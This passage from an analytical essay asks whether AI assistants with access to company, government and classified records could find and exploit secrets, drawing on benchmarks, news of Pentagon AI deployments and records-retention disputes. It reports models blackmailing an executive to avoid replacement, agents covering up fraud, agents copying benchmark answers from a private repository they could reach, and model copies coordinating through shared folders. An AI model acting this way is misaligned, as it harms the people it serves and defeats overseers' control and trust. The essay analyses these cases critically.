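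Repetition can change this. The researchers had carefully removed duplicates, whereas a deal team may mention the price hundreds of times. Bhatt and colleagues also cite work in which larger models memorized more of their training data. Some secrets are patterns, which a model could learn without storing any one conversation. If hundreds of a laboratory's engineers paste in code that uses the same unusual training method, a model could learn the method as a general way of writing such code. It might then suggest the method to a competitor who never asked for anybody's secret. Among the four test secrets, training on conversations is therefore much less likely to reveal a minister's negotiating limit than a laboratory's training method.

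### Models tuned on one company's records

When a company trains a model further on its own records, less data competes for space in the model, and the company wants the model to absorb the records. But its employees have different permissions. If the records include salary policies, someone outside the personnel department might get them from the model without opening a file.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that filters can't reliably prevent this. A filter on the output may detect a card number, but not whether an answer came from a document the person asking isn't allowed to read. Adding statistical noise during training can hide a single record, but a merger may leave traces in dozens of related documents, and enough noise to hide them all would make the model nearly useless.

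They propose a strict rule instead: a person may use a tuned model only if that person may open every document used to tune it. The company then has to choose between more readers and more records. Suppose it has 1,000 employees and 10,000 documents that everybody can open. Another 5,000 are open only to its 200 engineers, and 50 only to the twelve people on the deal team, none of whom is an engineer. There are three natural choices:

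| Who may use the model | Documents it can train on | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 200 engineers | 15,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 12 deal team members | 10,050 | 120,600 |

Unless an administrator names a group, the paper's method searches for the largest product, so it would build the model for everybody and leave out the merger. Microsoft offers an early version of this in Copilot Tuning, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument. The logic still seems sound, as long as the permissions are right.

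If permissions are wrong, tuning makes the mistake harder to undo. A folder shared with "everyone except external users" would count as open to the whole company and go into the company-wide model. Correcting the permissions a week later would hide the folder but leave the model's parameters unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permissions change and are sometimes wrong, and leave both problems to later work.

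They would apply the same principle to retrieval. When Alice asks an assistant to answer Bob's email, it should use only documents that both of them may open, unless she agrees to more. For a shared page, the check would cover everyone who can read it. This would have stopped Copilot from putting a fact from a merger email on a company wiki, as in the earlier example. It would also interrupt a lot of normal work, since people often write to colleagues to tell them something they couldn't look up.

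### One agent or many

Some people would say these paths are irrelevant, because copies of one model with a common goal already count as one agent. Karnofsky's scenario of several hundred million cooperating copies relies on a similar idea. The opposing view, closer to Lee's, is that systems with different information remain separate agents.

The first view is right about some kinds of action, because copies with the same parameters will often respond to the same situation in the same way. If all of them were disposed to hide a certain kind of mistake, they could do so in a million separate sessions without communicating, and it would be a serious error to treat them as a million independent witnesses.

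But copies can agree about what to do without knowing what the others have read. The copies in Silo-Bench had identical parameters, a common task and a working channel between them, and they still usually failed to assemble the answer. Without a channel, the seller's assistant wouldn't know the buyer's price even if the copies cooperated perfectly. By the earlier arithmetic, there is a 0.3 percent chance that at least one of ten loyal copies without a channel holds all five parts of the secret.

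Today's copies also probably lack a common goal in the relevant sense. One assistant is working for the buyer and the other for the seller. To pool the two prices, at least one would have to betray its user, and the other would have to recognize the offer and accept it.

A common goal could still help the copies pass information to each other. One copy could leave a fact in a shared folder, under a name that another would be likely to search for, and their identical parameters might make that name easier to guess. This would be easiest within one company, where many sessions can write to the same wiki. The buyer's and seller's assistants would need a place that both could access, such as a public website or the draft contract their lawyers exchange.

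## Whether models find and use the secrets within their reach

An assistant with access to a merger plan gives someone an advantage only if it finds the plan, recognizes that it matters, and uses it. These are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Signals and noise

In 1941, American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, but the attack on Pearl Harbor still surprised the United States. In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) explained this by distinguishing signals, the evidence that points to what an adversary will do, from noise, the mass of other evidence that is irrelevant or misleading. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she argued that the United States failed to see the signals amid the noise.

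Models remove part of this difficulty because they can read every message, while people who collect more than they can read will miss some. But a true signal may still look much like the false ones around it. Suppose a company has 40,000 records, ten of them about a secret merger, and a model flags 95 percent of the merger records and only 1 percent of the others. It would flag nine or ten merger records and about 400 others, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

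The model can reread the 410 flagged records with little compute. If its second mistakes are independent of its first, about nine merger records and four others will remain flagged. But if the false flags come from records about a takeover the company abandoned last year, those records will look just as relevant the second time.

### Searching a company's records

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test called HERB. It simulates a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 records, including Slack messages, meeting transcripts and code changes. One question is which features a team discussed but never built. To answer it, an agent has to collect proposals from chats and meetings and check them against the code. The best agent scored 33 out of 100 on HERB.

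The researchers also ran easier versions that did some of the searching for the model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the model received | Share of the company's text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company | 100% | 25.4 |
| Search tools for the right product's records | 3.3% | 41.9 |
| The full text of the right product's records | 3.3% | 76.6 |
| Only the records needed for the answer | 0.2% | 85.8 |

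In the hardest version, the model fell about 75 points short of a perfect score. It recovered 51 of those points when it could read one product's records in full, so most of the shortfall came from searching. An agent that used GPT-4o tended to accept the first result it found. But Gemini also misunderstood records it had been given, as the last row shows. Of 50 complete failures there, 32 involved faulty reasoning, such as assuming that people who discussed a product's previous release had also worked on it.

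Agents now do much better on a similar test, although scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents carry out research projects over Slack, which produced about 3,000 messages linked to real code and documents. The best agent, which used Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80 percent on 140 tasks, but most agents scored below 66 percent. Three human researchers, who could use AI tools, averaged 84.5 percent. Running the second-best agent on the whole test cost $143, about a dollar per task.

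Some of the tasks can't be answered from any single message. In 20 of them, the agent must work out, for example, who is leaving the work to others, or which two people are making arrangements without telling a third. The two best agents got 83 percent of these right, compared with 75 percent for the three humans. The sample is too small to show that agents are better at this, but the skill is close to what someone would need to find out from a company's chats who is hiding something.

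Humans still did better than agents on direct searches, 91 percent to 81 percent. When asked for the last meeting between two people, an agent might find a plausible one and check only the messages around it, missing a later meeting in another channel. Agents also treated plans as proof that something had been done. In one case, an agent looking for an unreliable team member gave up because no message described anyone that way, even though one person kept declining tasks and missing deadlines.

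Code names may protect a secret a little better than the earlier example of Project Heron suggested. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) suggests that vector search may work less well on company records than on public text, because the models behind it were trained on few internal code names and acronyms.

### Choosing between records that look alike

A company's files often contain several versions of the same fact. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 projects in which colleagues correct and revise their work while the old records stay in place. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of ten models, answered 68 percent of the 1,613 questions correctly when given 50 retrieved records for each. On questions about conflicting or superseded versions, it scored about 56 percent. In one example, a model correctly gave a project's current deadline but gave the same date when asked for the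 deadline before the last change.

Strong models did better when given more records. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 53 percent with ten records to 76 percent with 100. But Qwen3.5-2B, one of the weakest models, did slightly worse with 100 records than with 50, although the larger set contained more of the evidence. For a weak model, the added irrelevant material can outweigh the benefit of the added evidence.

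*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026) tests agents on questions for which the obvious record gives the wrong answer. In one, the agent must work out what credit a simulated company owes a customer. Under the contract the credit is zero, but at the end of a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points off for every month in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. To reach the correct answer of 15 percent, the agent has to find this promise among 3,506 recorded calls and then count the tickets in another system.

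Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, succeeded in all 12 attempts at four questions about remarks made on recorded calls when it used one of the study's two agent programs. This suggests that a secret mentioned even once on a recorded call is at risk. However, the test may have made the remarks easy to notice, because each was the last thing said on the call and was unrelated to the rest of the conversation.

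Twelve agents made 72 attempts at two other questions and answered correctly once. One question was which of several renewal offers a customer signed, when only one was still valid on the signing date. The other was which engineer has the most open tasks, when the company has moved its plans to a new project and left the old one in place. The four strongest agents made fewer searches on these questions than on any others and never declined to answer, which suggests that they found a plausible record and stopped. The study covers one simulated company and has no human comparison, but the pattern fits Wohlstetter's account. Reading many records with little effort helped the agents find the unusual remark but did little to help them tell similar records apart.

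### Secrets in databases

Some secrets appear only when somebody combines separate entries in a company's data, like the hiring freeze and the adviser's invoice in the earlier merger example. Companies' data is scattered, duplicated and inconsistent, which is why Ma, Shankar and colleagues built a benchmark of 104 questions across 17 datasets in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026). The calculations are no longer much of an obstacle. The four strongest models that Gruenbaum and colleagues tested answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions when they could run code and the question or a company document stated every rule.

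Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, compared two agent designs on 21 questions from users with four different levels of access. One agent turned each question into a database query and ran it. The other first checked the user's permissions and whether the data could answer the question. The first agent broke the access rules seven times and the second never did. They were equally accurate on the questions both answered, so the checks prevented disclosures without improving accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence about current models, because Ahmed names no model and gave both agents questions that had already been interpreted.

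Ahmed also points out that a refusal can reveal something. If an assistant tells an employee in accounts that it can't open the merger records, the employee learns that there is a merger.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the best-known test of whether a model that finds a secret and recognizes its value will use it to do harm. Researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the model. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive.

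Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, according to Fortune (2025). VentureBeat reports that the leading models had blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent when they faced both a threat to themselves and a conflict over their goals. In other scenarios, some models leaked sensitive defence blueprints or helped with corporate espionage.

Critics can object that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately limited the models' choices, and says that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. The researchers argue that the consistency across providers points to "a more fundamental risk" than a quirk of one company's training. This only partly answers the objection, because a scenario that pushes every model in the same direction would also produce consistent results.

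The objection is strong against anyone who treats 96 percent as a forecast. The experiment estimates how often a model acts once it has found a compromising fact, faces replacement and has few other options, not how often that situation arises. If agents ran ten million sessions a day and the model acted in 80 percent of such situations, one situation per million sessions would lead to eight attempts a day. One per ten billion would lead to an attempt about every three and a half years. These figures are assumptions, and no experiment with a fictional mailbox can show which rate is closer to the real one.

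The objection barely weakens the claim that a model is able to blackmail someone. But the experiment required little of the first two abilities, because the emails contained both facts and almost any reader would see that an affair could be used to pressure someone. It therefore mostly measured what the models would do with a secret, rather than how well they could find one.

The models in the experiment are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) extends the work to the opposite conflict, in which a company's interests clash with the law. It reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime for the company, which suggests that an agent can misuse a secret by keeping it as well as by revealing it.

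Agents have also found and used a real secret during an ordinary assignment. While developing SlackBench, Li and colleagues gave agents an access key that also opened the private repository containing the answers to the test. A few agents went straight to the repository and copied the answers, although nobody had threatened them or written a plot that led them there. Such cases were rare, and the answers served the task the agents already had.

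### Keeping confidences without a reminder

An assistant can also reveal a secret while only trying to finish its task, as CIMemories showed for personal facts. A company can try to prevent this with instructions. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of sales and customer-service agents, some agents were told to decline questions about other customers, internal operations and confidential company knowledge. Such rules are much harder to apply when the task requires some confidential facts and not others.

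*CI-Work* (2026) tests this harder case with 125 workplace tasks. Each task typically includes four facts that the agent needs to pass on and four that it should leave out. The rate of confidentiality violations ranged from about 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 51 percent for Grok-3. Agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to outsiders. A summary for a manager may therefore be riskier than a letter to a customer. The rates may be a poor guide to current products, because a language model wrote most of the tasks and judged the results, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 are now old.

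These leaks happen partly because the agent doesn't recognize that a fact should stay out of the message. Better recognition would probably reduce them, but it would also make an agent more capable of exploiting a secret on purpose. A higher confidentiality score therefore doesn't show that the risk of deliberate exploitation has fallen too.

### One person or a whole institution

An affair is an easy secret to use because it stays true, an agent can understand it without knowing the company's business, and one email is enough to make the threat. Agents can already infer a good deal about people from their messages, and the blackmail experiment shows that many models would exploit such a fact under pressure. Ability no longer seems to be the main limit on gaining leverage over one person. The larger uncertainty is how often a model would have a reason to try.

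Gaining an advantage over an institution requires much more judgment. A merger price may exist in several versions, and its value depends on what somebody else plans to do with it. Suppose a seller would accept $35 a share and expects to agree on $38, for a gain of $3. Its agent finds a record of the buyer's $40 limit, so it demands $39.50. If the record is current, the gain rises to $4.50. If the buyer has since lowered its limit to $39, the deal may collapse, leaving the seller with no gain.

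If the record is current with probability p, the expected gain from acting on the secret is 4.5p, so acting on it is worthwhile only if p is above 3 / 4.5, or 67 percent. An agent that identified the right version only 56 percent of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on conflicting and superseded records, would do better to ignore the secret. Real sellers can usually lower a demand after a refusal, which reduces the risk, but an outdated secret can still leave a seller worse off than having no secret.

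The search benchmarks also specify what the agent should look for. They don't test whether it can read a company's records and pick out the fact a rival would most want to know. The blueprint scenario doesn't measure this either, because a model can hand over a blueprint without understanding how anyone would use it. A more direct test would have two copies of an agent each negotiate the same simulated merger, one with access to the other side's records and one without. The difference in price would show how much the access was worth.

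A long negotiation would be even harder, because using a secret can reveal that somebody knows it. If the other country's negotiators reject every tariff below 8 percent and accept 8 at once, the minister may suspect they have learned her limit, and she may lower it before the next round.

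## Secrets held on isolated and classified networks

A company usually keeps its secrets in the same systems as its ordinary work, where an assistant can search for them, but states keep their most sensitive secrets on isolated networks that have no connection to the public internet. An assistant outside such a network can't search it, whatever permissions its user has. Since 2024, however, AI companies and government agencies have been installing models on these networks. Most of the public evidence of this comes from the United States.

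### Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

The United States classifies national security information by the harm its disclosure could cause: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A clearance lets a person see information up to a certain level, but only if their job requires that particular information, a condition called need-to-know. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments, each open only to people approved for it. An analyst with a top secret clearance who studies tank production has no right to read about a top secret codebreaking program.

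The military runs separate networks for secret and top secret material. Each may link offices around the world through encrypted lines, but a file can reach a less protected network only if somebody carries it there or sends it through a gateway that checks it.

People can still take secrets out of an isolated network. Jack Teixeira, who did computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He had a valid clearance, but his job did not require much of what he read, so the need-to-know rule had failed before anything left the network. Even small risks add up across many users. If each of 10,000 users independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a secret out in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 percent.

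Different kinds of secret normally reside in different places:

| Secret | Where it usually is | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Merger plan | A company's mail and file storage | Until the announcement |
| AI laboratory's training method | The company's code, logs and staff | Months or years |
| Troops' travel and supplies | Sensitive but unclassified networks | Days or weeks |
| Minister's negotiating limit | Her memory, briefing notes, sometimes a classified network | Until she changes it |
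| War plans | Secret and top secret networks | Often years |
| Names of spies | Top secret networks, in compartments | Decades |
| Missile submarine's exact position | The submarine itself | Hours |

### How AI models entered classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). About 10,000 people could in theory use it, although the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

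Anthropic followed with Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies were already using the models in classified environments, and they refuse to work with classified material less often than ordinary models do. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models can work at the top secret level. Anthropic also says that Palantir, a data-analysis company, built Claude into military work on classified networks. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and direct operations.

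GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors, is for less sensitive material. Its models have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud services that handle non-public, sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

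It is less clear how much those users let it read. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. But in September an official told a reporter that he or she could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the official claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official didn't describe taking government material home, but such a large difference in time gives less careful people a reason to do so.

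On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX would deploy AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies had not finished their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no starting dates, so the announcement doesn't show that all eight had models running on these networks.

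Anthropic was absent because it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven's users had already switched, and he said they were using ChatGPT and Grok. A federal judge had ruled the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic illegal in August, but a second case was still before an appeals court.

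By late November, the office in charge of these programs had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and was publishing less about itself. The office says its existing programs continue. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its website now names only two officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. Outsiders therefore know that commercial models work on American classified networks, but not how many secrets those models can access.

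### Reading and reporting

A model can read a secret on an isolated network without the secret reaching any session outside that network. The company delivers a copy of the model's parameters, the agency's staff give that copy their files, and nothing in this arrangement sends the contents back to the company. Microsoft's 2024 model was also static, so the files it read did not change its parameters. If it had summarized a report containing a spy's name, that would not have helped ChatGPT's users learn the name.

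To estimate what an outsider could learn, the earlier calculation therefore needs another fraction, the share of secrets read inside the network that somebody or something carries out. Suppose r, a and d are each 0.5, so that sessions inside have read one secret in eight. If one in 10,000 of those secrets leaves the network, the outsider can get at most one secret in 80,000, before any loss in storage or pooling.

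Secrets could get out through the provider's own staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will run and update its own safety software in the classified deployment, with the help of engineers and researchers who have security clearances. These people may see secrets at work and then return to their colleagues. The law forbids them to pass the secrets on, but it didn't stop Teixeira. OpenAI doesn't explain which results of its safety checks, if any, leave the classified environment. The agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new one. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using an Anthropic model in May despite the ban.

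Training models on classified data would weaken the separation further. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying an MIT Technology Review report, describes discussions about training military versions of commercial models on material such as surveillance reports. The training would use a copy of the model in accredited data centers, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first.

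A copy trained this way would not expose secrets to outsiders as long as its parameters stayed inside. The greater danger is to need-to-know restrictions, because the copy could reveal material from one compartment to people cleared only for another, just as a model tuned on a company's records can reveal files to employees who lack permission to open them. Under Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule, only people cleared for everything in the training data could use the copy. Suppose the data come from five compartments, and each of 10,000 users has an independent 30 percent chance of access to each one. Then about 24 people (10,000 × 0.3^5) could use the model. The real number would be higher, since people with access to one compartment often have access to related ones, but a model meant for the whole department would have to leave out most of the compartments.

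A model on an isolated network can affect events outside it even if the model never reports anything. Some models in classified environments have analyzed targets in Iran, according to The Decoder. Suppose an officer has an hour to recommend a target and reads a model's two-page summary instead of the 400 intelligence reports. The summary leaves out three reports that cast doubt on whether a building is still in military use. That omission may affect where a missile lands, even though no secret has left the network. Like the agent in the executive's mailbox, the model can have this effect without storing or pooling secrets.

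Tests of the public version may reveal some of the faults that would cause such an omission, because the copies start with similar parameters. The tests reveal less about a version adapted for classified work, particularly if it refuses fewer requests.

AI could also help decide which secrets can legally leave the network. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of ACME, an Air Force system that automates classification decisions, to take place within six months. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. Specially designated officials have traditionally made those decisions.

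There is a good case for trying it, because hundreds of officials now make these decisions with old software, often classify too much, and face a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Over-classification also keeps information from people who need it, including allies. But if such a system cleared the whole backlog and wrongly released just one page in 100,000, it would make 1,400 sensitive pages public. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and nobody has published a comparison of the two. A single reference might also become a target, since spies could use a list of what a state classifies to decide where to look.

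### Where the submarine is

A missile submarine on patrol records its exact position in its navigation system, so r is close to 1. The captain and the people who navigate know the position, but most of the crew don't need to. The submarine can receive messages but avoids transmitting, because a signal could reveal its location. Commanders ashore would therefore normally know the area they assigned to the submarine but not its position within that area. Allies may know even less. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew knowing the other was there.

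How quickly a leaked position becomes outdated depends on the submarine's speed. At an assumed 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 5t nautical miles t hours after the leak. The area in square nautical miles is

A = π(5t)²

This gives about 79 square nautical miles after an hour and about 45,000 after a day, an area larger than Greece. Coordinates that an assistant had stored for a week would be almost useless to anyone.

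A submarine's patrol area and date of return stay current longer than its exact position, and staff ashore have to record them. An assistant that schedules repairs needs the date of return and a list of faulty parts, but not the patrol area. One that helps plan patrols needs the area, because the planners must keep their own submarines apart. That assistant would belong on an isolated network, in a compartment with few users, and it would still have no access to the exact position.

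Only an assistant aboard would have an ordinary use for the position, for example to suggest a course. Even if it read the coordinates every minute, it could not report them without access to the radio. It could do harm by recommending a course past an enemy's sensors, although the navigator could check the course against a chart. No navy appears to have said publicly that it gives a general-purpose assistant this information. For the exact position, a is therefore probably close to zero, and the secrecy barrier holds against assistants as long as navies keep it that way.

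### Sensitive facts on ordinary networks

An isolated network protects a secret much less when related facts have to circulate outside it. A submarine's crew need train tickets, spare parts and dental appointments, and the people who arrange these mostly work on unclassified systems.

Unclassified military email has exposed sensitive information. In July 2023, the Financial Times reported that people writing to US military addresses had for years mistyped ".mil" as ".ml", the internet domain of Mali. A contractor who managed Mali's domain had collected about 117,000 of the misdirected messages since January. None was marked classified, but they included crew lists for ships, maps of bases, and the itinerary and hotel room numbers for a visit to Indonesia by the Army's chief of staff. During the few nights of such a visit, a hostile government might value a general's room number more than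 many classified reports.

GenAI.mil handles material at this level. If the Pentagon connects it to inboxes, as the official hoped, GenAI.mil will be able to read messages like the ones that went to Mali. Officials also discuss operations on private messaging apps, which no classification system controls.

Unclassified records can reveal more together than separately. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned Lawrence that an adversary can learn something sensitive by combining pieces that were declassified separately. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example from an executive at Broadcom, which sells security software. In it, an AI system turns well-protected logistics records into an assessment of military weaknesses.

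Under American classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified if it reveals something the separate facts do not. A clerk who types such a collection can notice that it is now classified and move it to a classified network. An AI assistant may produce one when answering a routine question about spare parts, and the answer then stays in an unclassified chat history until somebody recognizes that it is classified.

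## What officials keep out of writing

Isolated networks protect secrets that officials have written down. Officials can also write down fewer secrets, and even an assistant inside the network cannot find the ones they leave out. This lowers r, the fraction of secrets on record, in the calculation of F.

Suppose the trade minister wants her chief negotiator to know that she will accept a tariff of up to 8 percent. She can tell him on a walk and leave no record. She can let an official record the talk only as "the minister gave guidance on the tariff". She can send the figure in a message that disappears after a day, or in an ordinary email that she deletes when the negotiations end.

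| Practice | What an assistant can read at the time | What an investigator can find a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Never recording | Nothing, unless a device is listening | What the two people remember |
| Recording thinly | That she gave guidance, but not the figure | The same, plus what they remember |
| Disappearing messages | The figure, until the message disappears | Copies that somebody made in time |
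| Deleting later | The figure | Other copies and backups |

An assistant that reads messages and records as they are made cannot read a secret that officials never write down, or the details they leave out. Disappearing messages and later deletion mainly prevent later discovery. If an assistant on the negotiator's phone checks his messages every Δ hours, and a message lasts T hours, the chance that the assistant reads it is T / Δ, or 1 if T is larger than Δ. An assistant that summarizes new messages once a day will read every message that lasts a day, but only about 4 percent of those that last an hour. One that processes each message on arrival will read them all.

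The provider may still have the figure in the assistant's summary after both people have lost the message.

### Decisions without papers

In 2004, a committee under Lord Butler, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* quotes the committee's concern that the informality of Tony Blair's government risked reducing "the scope for informed collective political judgement". Blair agreed that small groups planning military operations would in future meet formally as Cabinet committees.

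Butler's criticism was limited. In the closing paragraph of his conclusions, the text for Hennessy's lecture in *Informality and Circumscription* (2004), he denied that government procedures had generally become less effective. He also noted that officials had written excellent papers on Iraq, which the Cabinet did not discuss. An assistant with access to the government's files in 2002 could have read those papers, but it would have learned much less about how Blair and his closest colleagues weighed them, because they did much of that in conversation.

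### Copies that survive a timer

British officials used WhatsApp heavily during the pandemic. Martin Reynolds, the prime minister's principal private secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he could not remember why he had set an important group's messages to disappear (PoliticsHome, *Top Civil Servant "Cannot Recall" Why He Turned On WhatsApp Disappearing Messages*).

Many records survived anyway. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has made more than 7,000 documents public, including WhatsApp chats and private diaries, according to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette. One exhibit, *Extract of Anthony Harbinson’s WhatsApp messages from PSS (Covid 19) Group*, comes from a single participant and covers dates from March 2020 to October 2021. Each member of a group chat has a copy of the messages, so everyone's messages survive if one member keeps them.

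In March 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the times of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist from *The Atlantic* whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, later asked for the messages but received only some. Signal had automatically deleted others, so the office had to rely on the journalist's copy.

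The strike plan had left several other traces, according to the same investigation:

1. At 8:54 p.m. on 14 March, the commander in charge of the strikes emailed the plan to Hegseth's office and other senior officials over the military's secret-level network.
2. The next morning, Hegseth's daily information packet included a copy of the email.
3. At 11:44 a.m., Hegseth sent many of the details to the Signal group from his personal phone.
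4. At 12:55 p.m., the commander emailed revised times, which no longer matched those in the Signal message.
5. The first strikes began at about 1:45 p.m.

An assistant with access to the commander's email could have read the plan almost 15 hours before Hegseth posted it, and would also have received the corrected times. The Signal timer deleted some of the copies that investigators wanted, but such an assistant could still have read the plan in the emails. Those emails were needed because the people overseeing the strikes had to know when they would happen.

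Hegseth declined an interview but said in a written statement that the details did not need classification. The inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide this, but found that he had broken Pentagon rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app. The inspector general also found that Hegseth and his office had failed to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days, as the law requires. A Pentagon lawyer blamed Hegseth's busy work and travel schedule but provided no documents to support this.

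There may have been another copy. News From The States reports that eight officials described several Signal groups Hegseth had created. One official said Hegseth had posted the same details in a group called "Defense Team Huddle".

People also use disappearing messages for security. Heise online's *Signal Messenger* reports that a 2022 European Commission checklist recommends them partly because they reduce the risk of leaks. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had the feature turned on when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sent her a message about a trade agreement with South America. The Commission said the message merely repeated a position France had already communicated, according to Euronews (2025). If so, the timer hid only that Macron had pressed the position personally.

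A journalist requested the message in January 2024, and von der Leyen's office did not act on the request for 15 months. The European Ombudsman found maladministration (*Commission asked to retain text messages sent by heads of state*, 2026). The Ombudsman could not establish whether the message had disappeared before or after the request arrived. She asked the Commission to keep messages between its members and national leaders or ministers for a reasonable period.

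### Recycled phones and careful wording

The best-known dispute over von der Leyen's messages concerns texts she exchanged with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, while the European Union was buying Covid-19 vaccines. The New York Times learned of them in 2021 by interviewing Bourla, according to another Euronews report (2025). When a Times journalist asked for the texts, the Commission replied that it did not have them.

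In May 2025, the EU's General Court annulled that refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Access to documents* (2025) explains that courts normally believe an institution that denies having a document, but the Times had produced enough evidence to rebut that presumption, so the Commission had to give a credible explanation for not having the texts. It had not described its searches in detail or made clear whether the texts had been deleted, manually or automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. The judgment does not establish what the texts contained.

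*EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased* (Cook, 2025) reports that the Commission gave a fuller account in July. It wrote that von der Leyen's top adviser had looked at the texts in 2021 and found that they only helped to arrange calls, so the Commission had not kept them. It added that her phone had since been replaced several times and the old ones had been "formatted and recycled". If the Commission is right about the contents, the texts never contained the terms of the vaccine deal, and an assistant reading them on her phone in 2021 would have had access to the timing of her calls with Bourla but not to what they said.

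From 2008, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless somebody changed the setting, and it kept doing so after receiving notice to preserve evidence in an antitrust investigation. It also trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects so that legal privilege might protect them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports these findings from Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 ruling that Google was a monopolist. Mehta thought the training had worked, because the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier antitrust cases.

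Other judges reached similar conclusions. In Epic Games' case over Google's app store, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) recalled its finding that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant chats. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that the judge let the jury assume the lost chats would have hurt Google. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable in a case about online advertising in April 2025. She criticized Google's "systemic disregard" for the rules on preserving evidence. But neither she nor Mehta imposed sanctions, because the surviving evidence was enough to decide against Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports Brinkema's reasoning.

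An assistant that indexed Google's chats as employees wrote them would have read the ones they later deleted. Careful wording would also hide less from it. Lawyers who search millions of emails for "dominance" will miss a message about "making sure nobody else can get in", but vector search can find it by its meaning. Copying in a lawyer may keep an email out of court, but the assistant can still read it. Of Google's methods, leaving the substance out of writing entirely would work best against an assistant.

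### Whether disclosure laws drive officials off paper

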